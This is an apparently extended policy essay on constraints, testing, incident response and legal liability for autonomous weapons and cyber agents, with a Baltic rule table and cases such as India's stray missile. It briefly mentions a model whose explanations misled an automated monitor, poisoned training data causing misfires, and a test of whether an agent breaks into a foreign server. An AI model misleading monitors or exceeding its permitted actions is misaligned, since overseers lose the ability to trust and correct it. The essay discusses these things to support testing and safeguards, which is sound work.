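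Directive 3000.09 would not cover an automated cyber counter-attack, because the Department of Defense excluded cyberspace capabilities from it. Other rules may apply, but anyone designing such a system should voluntarily adopt the directive's requirements for senior approval and for stopping or asking an operator. A person should also approve each counter-attack, because the argument that human approval takes too long is weak here and the harm could be as great as a missile's.

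### When orders are missing, false or out of date

Relying on orders creates new ways for a system to fail, because orders may not arrive or someone may forge them. Lost communications are the most likely problem. The rules should treat silence as missing information and never as a sign that headquarters has been destroyed, a possibility B-59's crew had to consider. A weapon that loses its link should fall back to defending people against an immediate attack. Under the directive, a weapon outside its limits must stop or request instructions, so it must stop if it can't request them. An opponent could jam the link to force it to stop. A crew stationed at the weapon, with authority to act on the last valid order, would make jamming less useful.

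#### Forged and repeated orders

Real declarations of war are so rare that false ones may outnumber them. Suppose a genuine order to switch to the conflict posture comes once in 50 years, while a forgery, a mistake or a message from a drill comes once in ten. Without authentication, an order has only a one-in-six chance of being genuine. If a check stops 99 of every 100 false orders, an order that passes it has about a 95 per cent chance of being genuine. A second check of the same quality would raise that to 99.95 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If both checks rely on the same key, someone who steals the key can pass both.

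A genuine order can be dangerous too if someone records it and sends it again. Serial numbers and expiry times prevent that, provided the attacker can't change the system's clock.

Orders to tighten the weapon's limits are harder to handle. A false "hold fire" could disarm the weapon just before an attack, but if the weapon waits to verify a real one, it could shoot down an airliner. The weapon should apply the order at once, request confirmation over another channel, and return to its earlier limits if none comes within a few minutes. This doesn't break the rule against loosening, because the last authenticated order still applies.

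#### Authorities that disagree

The chief of defence might declare an armed conflict while the prime minister's office says there isn't one, so the rules should name one authority for each system and a line of succession in case that person can't be reached. If two valid orders still conflict, the system follows the more restrictive one until a named person resolves the disagreement.

Following the more restrictive order doesn't always produce an answer. The national cyber agency might tell the power company to disconnect from the grid operator while the energy regulator orders it to stay connected. Either order could hurt outsiders, so neither is clearly more restrictive. Someone has to decide beforehand which body has final authority over the electricity supply, because the agent has no good way to choose.

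#### Wartime permissions that stay on

Every order that loosens a limit should expire at a stated time unless someone renews it. Otherwise a permission granted in a frightening week may still be in force two years later, when nobody remembers why. But an order that expires every 12 hours needs about 360 renewals in six months, and by then the officer will probably be signing without reading. Six hours makes sense for permission to shoot at intruders, while extra login checks can run for a week. The system should warn the officer before an order expires, and basic self-defence should never expire.

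A disputed ceasefire, like the one in the Iran war, shows why the records need to be separate. The estimated probability of attack should stay high after the ceasefire, since fighting often resumes. The permission to attack targets by status should end as soon as the named authority accepts the ceasefire, and a new order can restore it if the war resumes. Protections for civilians and prisoners should continue until lawyers confirm that they no longer apply, which may be much later. With a single "war" switch, an official would have to either leave the permission to attack in force or lower the estimate and end the protections too early.

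### A rule table for the Baltic night

The following rules are for the three systems in the opening example. Officials would have to replace the numbers with their own.

| | Power company's agent | Monitoring agent | Weapon near the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any posture | Record, warn, block an address for an hour, isolate office computers | Report each event with its sources | Track; fire at an object less than 60 seconds from hitting people, if two sensors agree and it is too small or too fast to carry anyone |
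| Added at heightened alert | Extra login checks for staff | Hourly reports | Fire at a confirmed uncrewed intruder in closed airspace, unless an operator objects within 20 seconds |
| Added in armed conflict | Nothing | Nothing | Fire at types of target the commander has listed, after precautions for civilians |
| Needs a named person each time | Isolating the heating controls, unless the probability of attack there is above 17 per cent | Calling events an "attack" or "coordinated" | Any other shot, including any at something that may carry people |
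| Never | Enter or disrupt outside computers | Change any system's posture | Fire across the border without a separate order |
| Who may raise the posture | The national cyber agency, by signed notice | The head of the monitoring office | The air commander for heightened alert; the chief of defence for armed conflict |
| An order lapses after | 7 days | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| If contact fails | Continue, and call the engineer on site | Store reports and mark them late | Use only the "any posture" row |

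The night would then go roughly as follows.

- At 00:10 the disk-erasing program starts on two office computers. The agent blocks it, saves a copy of the memory, disables the stolen accounts and isolates the office network. It puts the chance that the program has reached the heating controls at 10 per cent, which is below the level needed to isolate them, so it calls an engineer and leaves them connected. The posture plays no part in any of this.
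- At 01:10 the undersea cable fails. The monitoring agent reports the fault, three ships that were nearby and the winter storm. It lists the malware as a separate event. Its draft headline contains the word "coordinated", so the duty officer has to approve it, and she takes the word out.
- At 02:30 the drone crosses the border, 15 kilometres from a barracks. Radar and a camera agree that it is small and uncrewed. At 180 km/h it covers three kilometres a minute, so the weapon could fire by itself only in the last three kilometres. The air commander could authorise a shot earlier but waits. At 02:33 the drone is six kilometres from the barracks when it turns east, and the weapon keeps tracking it until it leaves.
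- At 02:50 the air commander raises the weapon's posture to heightened alert and gives the drone as the reason. The estimating software does not count the order as new evidence. The new permission stays inactive until the aviation authority confirms at 03:15 that it has closed the airspace.
- At 03:40 radar shows a slow object with no transponder signal in the closed area. The camera can't see through the snow, so nothing confirms that the object is uncrewed. The weapon asks the operator, who learns from the rescue service that it is a helicopter collecting a patient.
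- At 05:00 the weapon loses its link to headquarters. No operator could object to a shot, so it goes back to the "any posture" row.
- At 08:50 the order lapses, and the commander doesn't renew it.

The table would fail in some other situations. If the drone had been heading for an unstaffed electrical substation, the weapon would not have fired, because the automatic rule protects only people in immediate danger. The city might then have lost its heating. An official could add the substation to the protected places, but each addition enlarges the area in which the weapon might shoot at a friendly country's stray drone.

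The power company's column barely changes between postures, so an attacker would gain very little there by forging a declaration of war.

### Tests before anyone switches it on

The owner should refuse to accept a system until it has passed tests that resemble the situations most likely to mislead it.

Testers can start by running the Baltic night scenario with contradictory evidence, such as a drone that radar shows approaching and a camera shows leaving. The system passes if it reports the contradiction and stays within the limits. Ramos, whose inputs all agreed, thinks software that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. Testers should also include cases where all the inputs agree because they share one faulty source.

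Next, the testers should give the system a problem that it has no permitted way to solve. For example, an attack continues from a foreign server, the plant's old firewall can't block it, and the hosting company doesn't answer. The system should do what it is allowed to do, say plainly that it can't stop the attack, and hand over to a person. It fails if it breaks into the server, even if that saves the plant. The testers also need to confirm that the system can hand over, since an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times with a command that did not work.

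Testers should send the agent a false declaration of war in several forms, including a news report, a minister's speech, an unsigned order and a properly signed order left over from last year's exercise. Some should come after the agent has taken hundreds of steps, because reminders of its limits may have lost their effect by then. The testers compare what the agent does with and without the declaration, and its permitted responses should be the same in both cases. They must also send a genuine order and check that it works, because otherwise an agent that ignores every order would pass.

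In Erskine's policy report, Deeks suggests that close allies test how their AI systems interact, both as partners and as adversaries. A border weapon that passes every test when tested alone might still react badly to a neighbour's weapon.

#### Counting false alarms and misses separately

A useless system can still get a high accuracy score. If 10 of 1,000 simulated nights contain a real attack, a system that never responds is right on 99 per cent of nights but misses every attack. The Department of Defense guards against this by specifying in its definition of failure that reducing risk to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets". Testers should report false alarms as a share of nights without an attack, and missed attacks as a share of all attacks, for each response and each posture.

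Tests also need enough runs. If a weapon never fires wrongly in 300 independent quiet nights, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent a night, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such nights without an error. Simulation can supply that many, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation is realistic.

In her brief, Deeks expects adversaries to forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's, and she advises states to be hesitant about deploying systems that are no more accurate than people. A weapon that fires as many wrongful shots as a human crew could therefore still be more likely to start a war, which is a reason to set the pass mark high.

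The results apply only to the version tested. If the developer updates the model or someone changes the instructions, the owner has to repeat the tests before putting the new version into service.

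## Stopping, explaining and answering for a wrong response

A system that has passed all its tests can still hit the wrong target. On the Baltic night, the weapon near the border referred a slow object to its operator, who learned that it was a rescue helicopter. Suppose instead that a flaw in the recognition software causes the weapon to misidentify a neighbouring state's military rescue helicopter as a small attack drone. The weapon fires on its own, and the interceptor hits the helicopter just across the border, killing four people. The government's actions in the next hour may determine whether the neighbour shoots back.

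### The first hour

The government has to stop related systems, save the records, tell its own command, tell the other side and repair the harm, roughly in that order. The first four should all start within minutes, because if the government finishes its investigation before contacting the other side, it will do so too late.

The halt should cover every system that could make the same mistake. If ten weapons run the faulty recognition software, any of them could wrongly fire next, just as NORAD's faulty chip later caused a second false warning. But turning off every air defence in the country would leave it open to attack, and an opponent might provoke an error to achieve this. The owner therefore needs to list beforehand which systems share software, sensors or orders, and plan a fallback for each. The ten weapons could switch to firing only when a crew member approves the shot. Someone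 also has to test the stop command, which must not depend on the part that failed.

Records are easy to lose in the rush to restore service, as the operators at the smaller Polish plant found when they reset their controllers. The weapon should continuously copy its log to a separate machine that it can't alter. For the helicopter, investigators would need:

- what each sensor reported, with times, before any software interpreted it
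- what the software concluded, and how probable it thought an attack was
- the posture in force, the serial number of the order that set it, and the rule that permitted the shot
- the versions of the software and instructions in use
- who received a warning, what their screens showed and what they answered

Investigators would learn little from an entry that contained only the word "self-defence". If the entry includes the rule about objects less than 60 seconds from hitting people, and shows that the software wrongly classified the helicopter as too small to carry anyone, they can trace the fault to the recognition software rather than to an officer's order. An agent built on a language model should log its commands and their results separately from its explanations, because Claude Mythos 5's explanations misled an automated monitor.

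The duty officer's first report to command needs only the known facts: what fired, where, whether anything else is in the air, and which systems have stopped. The US memorandum on private cyber operations imposes a similar duty to stop and report. The rules should name an official who may speak to the neighbour at any hour without waiting for a cabinet meeting. Allies who share the radar picture need the report too, or they may mistake the neighbour's reaction for an unprovoked attack.

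The message to the neighbour should say that nobody ordered an attack on it, that no more shots are coming, that the related weapons are on hold, and that rescuers can approach safely. Officials can prepare a translated version with blanks for the time and place. The message shouldn't give an unconfirmed cause, because a later correction will look like a changed story. For three days Iran denied shooting down Flight 752, which made its later account of an operator's error harder to believe.

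Repair starts with the rescue and may end years later with compensation. A government that denies legal responsibility can still pay compensation, as the United States did in 1996 for the families of those killed by the *Vincennes*. If a cyber agent has disabled a clinic's server abroad, the agent's owner can send the clinic a list of every command the agent ran, so that staff can reverse them. Before the border weapons return to automatic mode, engineers should reproduce the error and show that they have fixed it. They may be unable to, as at NORAD in 1979, so the rules should specify who may restore automatic mode in that case.

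### Why the neighbour may not believe it

A state that had shot down the helicopter on purpose, perhaps to test the neighbour's reaction, would also call it an accident, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Suppose the neighbour thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If 95 per cent of states that had made a mistake would claim an accident, and so would 90 per cent of attackers, the claim raises the probability of an accident from 50 to only 51 per cent. Now suppose the government also puts its border weapons on hold and invites the neighbour's investigators in. If 60 per cent of states that had made a mistake would do all three, but only 5 per cent of attackers would, the probability rises to about 92 per cent.

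A government that admits an embarrassing mistake may still not be believed. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed an outdated map. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026), the CIA had revised that map in 1997 and 1998 but missed the embassy's move in 1996. The Chinese government rejected the explanation, and many people in China could not believe that a military so well equipped would make such a basic error. A government that has praised its automated weapon as highly accurate may meet the same disbelief if it says the weapon made a mistake.

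Machine errors can be even harder to explain. Deeks points out that developers may never establish why a system went wrong. A government that says it doesn't know why its weapon fired may be telling the truth, but a deliberate attacker could say the same thing. The government may also not know at first whether somebody tampered with the weapon.

Records help if the neighbour can tell that nobody has rewritten them. Software can compute a short fingerprint of each hour's log and send it to a neutral body straight away. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but an altered log would produce a different one. If the government later hands over the log, the neighbour can check whether it matches the fingerprint, though a match can't prove that the sensors were right or that the original entries were honest. Governments will hesitate to show a rival how well their radar works, so they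 should decide in advance which parts of the log a foreign investigator may see.

### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, without a warhead, into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from launch until it crashed near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes later, 124 kilometres inside the country. It damaged property but killed nobody.

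India said nothing in public for two days. Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March, and the next day India admitted that it had accidentally fired a missile during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan called India's inquiry inadequate, but the dispute remained diplomatic.

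Bloomberg reported that Indian officers had shut down missile systems to prevent another launch but had not used the hotline between the two armies. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, then held back because something about the Indian launch seemed wrong. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it's uncertain how close Pakistan came to firing.

Several things helped that had little to do with India's handling of the error. The single missile carried no explosives and hit no one. The two armies had also kept to a renewed ceasefire in Kashmir for a year, so Pakistan had little reason to expect war. India's admission and the dismissals probably made it easier for Pakistan to take the matter no further, but they came too late to affect the decision in the first hour.

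In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and India struck Pakistani air bases with missiles. If the stray missile had arrived during that fighting, Pakistan would probably have treated it as part of the attack. The fighting ended after senior officers spoke over the hotline that India had reportedly not used in 2022.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

A hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Even a call that goes through may come too late to stop an exchange of fire between automated systems. Governments can reduce that danger by agreeing in advance how their systems will behave when they meet.

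The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. It required ships to keep clear of each other and to signal before dangerous manoeuvres, and it banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. The navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have, and each crew could see whether the other was complying.

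In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems at sea and in the air. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, argues for one that would also guide governments after an accident and give them ways to avoid a conflict. She thinks the time is right because the technology is mature enough for military use but its final form can still be influenced.

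One of Deeks's invented scenarios shows what such rules could do. Two states' uncrewed submarines meet just outside the first state's territorial waters, and each reacts as its designers intended:

1. The first state's submarines approach and use sonar to examine the others.
2. The second state's submarines jam the sonar.
3. The first state's submarines treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots.
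4. The second state's submarines treat the shots as an attack and sink them with missiles.

A minimum distance would prevent the first step, and a rule that jamming alone never justifies shooting would prevent the third. A hotline could not prevent either step, because the exchange might be over before anyone picked up the phone, but a call could still stop the two navies from fighting further.

The comparison with the 1972 agreement has limits. A captain can recognise an unusual signal and improvise, while software follows an agreed rule only if its designers built it in. The model also fits cyber operations badly, because a navy can watch another ship turn away but can't easily see why a foreign agent entered a server. And rules against accidents do little to restrain a state that wants a confrontation. In 1988, with the agreement in force, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American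 ships in the Black Sea. Even so, rules on distance and warning shots would be a small burden, and a state that broke them could less credibly claim to have made a mistake.

### What governments have agreed

No agreement in force by late 2026 covers autonomous weapons as the 1972 agreement covered ships. The closest is a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it sets no procedure for telling another state that this has happened.

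The United States and China have gone further with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. The quoted commitments don't define an incident or say how quickly anyone must report one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says China's statement gave few details.

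The channel may not reach the officers who would need it after a mistaken shot. The Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks in mid-November.

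Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of their agreement, both from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, AI may not act alone in "major military actions". The first would rule out a border weapon that intercepts a drone by itself, but the second probably would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

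### Deeks's standard of care

If the government can't settle the matter with the neighbour, lawyers will ask whether the shot broke international law. The UN Charter has no rule for a state that honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. On a strict reading, self-defence requires a real armed attack, so force based on a mistaken belief is unlawful. But after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for a factual mistake, and Britain, France, Japan and several others seemed to accept this.

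Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, judged on what it could have known at the time. She applies this standard to the two colliding fleets and to two other hypothetical accidents.

In the flawed-system scenario, a state's armed uncrewed submarines malfunction, mistake two foreign warships' lawful passage for an imminent attack, and sink the ships. The state may not have broken the law if it built and tested the submarines carefully, but it has to prove that, and may owe compensation anyway. Deeks adds that a reasonable state would then deactivate the submarines and thoroughly retest them.

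In the poisoned-system scenario, a second state corrupts the data used to train the submarines. The submarines then misidentify a third state's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, as a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval centre on land. If the data was poisoned before the submarines' owner tested them, the owner is probably responsible, because good tests should have revealed the problem. If it was poisoned afterwards and security was reasonable, the owner might plead *force majeure*, the defence that an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible. That defence fails if the owner had accepted the risk of such an event. The state that poisoned the data is also more likely to be responsible if it could foresee that the submarines would fire missiles as a result.

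Deeks thinks both states with colliding fleets acted unreasonably, because uncrewed vessels are now common enough that each should have expected its fleet to meet the other's and tested for it.

Ordinary good practice means enough suitable training data, realistic tests and a legal review of the weapon. Deeks wants three further checks before deployment: very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break it, and trials against an opposing system. If governments think this goes beyond what reasonableness requires, she suggests they adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". She would also judge precautions for civilians under the law of war by reasonableness, so the cruise ship, unlike the warships, raises the question of whether those precautions were reasonable.

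A mistaken shot in self-defence is therefore easier to excuse than a mistaken countermeasure. Good faith does not excuse the countermeasure, even if it did far less harm.

### Whether unlawful force requires intention

Deeks asks whether a mistaken belief in an attack can excuse a use of force, while Buchan asks whether an unintended strike breaks the Charter's ban on force at all. Most writers on the subject think the ban covers only intentional force, and the most common version of this view requires intent to use force against the particular state that was hit. On that version, the border weapon's owner did not break the ban, because it never meant to attack the neighbour.

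Those writers rely partly on the Belgrade bombing. China complained afterwards that the bombing had violated its sovereignty and the protection of diplomats, but it did not expressly invoke the ban on force. Buchan answers that China held NATO responsible "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said the bombing had violated the Charter. None of the three states named the ban, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

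His better evidence comes from recent government statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, and the African Union uses similar language. But a few statements on how to classify cyber operations may not show what states would accept for a missile fired by mistake. The United States still lists intent as one factor among several.

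Buchan would instead hold a state responsible if the harm would not have happened without its deployment of the system and a reasonable state would have foreseen it. This is stricter than a test of negligence, because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for foreseeable harm. If malware built for one sealed nuclear plant escapes and damages computers elsewhere, its makers are responsible for the damage despite their efforts to contain it, though they would not be responsible for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. If a state hasn't tested a system well enough to predict its behaviour, Buchan treats almost anything the system does as foreseeable.

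Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, supports this approach for AI-enabled cyber operations. He argues that investigators may be unable to find any human intention behind such a system's actions. Data poisoning is also well documented, so a state can't easily call it unforeseeable unless the method was highly sophisticated or new.

If a violation required intention, the victim would often be unable to prove one. But Buchan's rule may make a government slower to admit an accident if the admission sounds like a confession that it broke the Charter. Buchan expects that governments will often settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy.

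Even if the shot was unlawful, the neighbour may not have a right to shoot back. One mistaken shot may not amount to an armed attack, and Deeks argues that a cautious victim who believes the explanation should conclude that force is unnecessary. Calling the neighbour in the first hour and holding back the other weapons therefore matter legally as well as diplomatically.

### The helicopter under each test

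The same four deaths could have different legal consequences depending on what the government knew and did beforehand. The table shows how each approach would apply to the owner of the border weapon.

| What went wrong | If intention is required | Buchan | Deeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the weapon on helicopters | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| Careful tests missed a fault that nobody could have foreseen | No breach | No breach | No breach if the owner proves its care; the stricter standard also requires the extra checks |
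| The owner knew of a small error rate and accepted it | Probably no breach | Probably a breach if an accident was likely across all its weapons | Arguable; probably a breach under the stricter standard |
| An opponent altered the software through a known weakness | No breach | Breach | Probably a breach |
| An opponent used a method nobody had seen before | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach if security was strong |

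The case in the third row may be the most common in practice. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful shot on any night. If a country runs 100 of them for 100 nights, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 63 per cent. The officials who approved the weapons could hardly call the result unforeseeable, even if every weapon had passed its tests.

To defend itself under either Buchan's or Deeks's approach, the government would need records from before the accident. These should include the full test results, including failures, the expected number of errors across all the weapons, the legal review, the friendly hackers' reports, and the trials against other states' systems. The government would also need to show that it had kept the weapon secure after deployment and acted on earlier warnings. Once one helicopter has been lost, a second error of the same kind is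 foreseeable, so a government that returns the weapons to automatic mode without fixing the fault will find it very hard to defend another such error.
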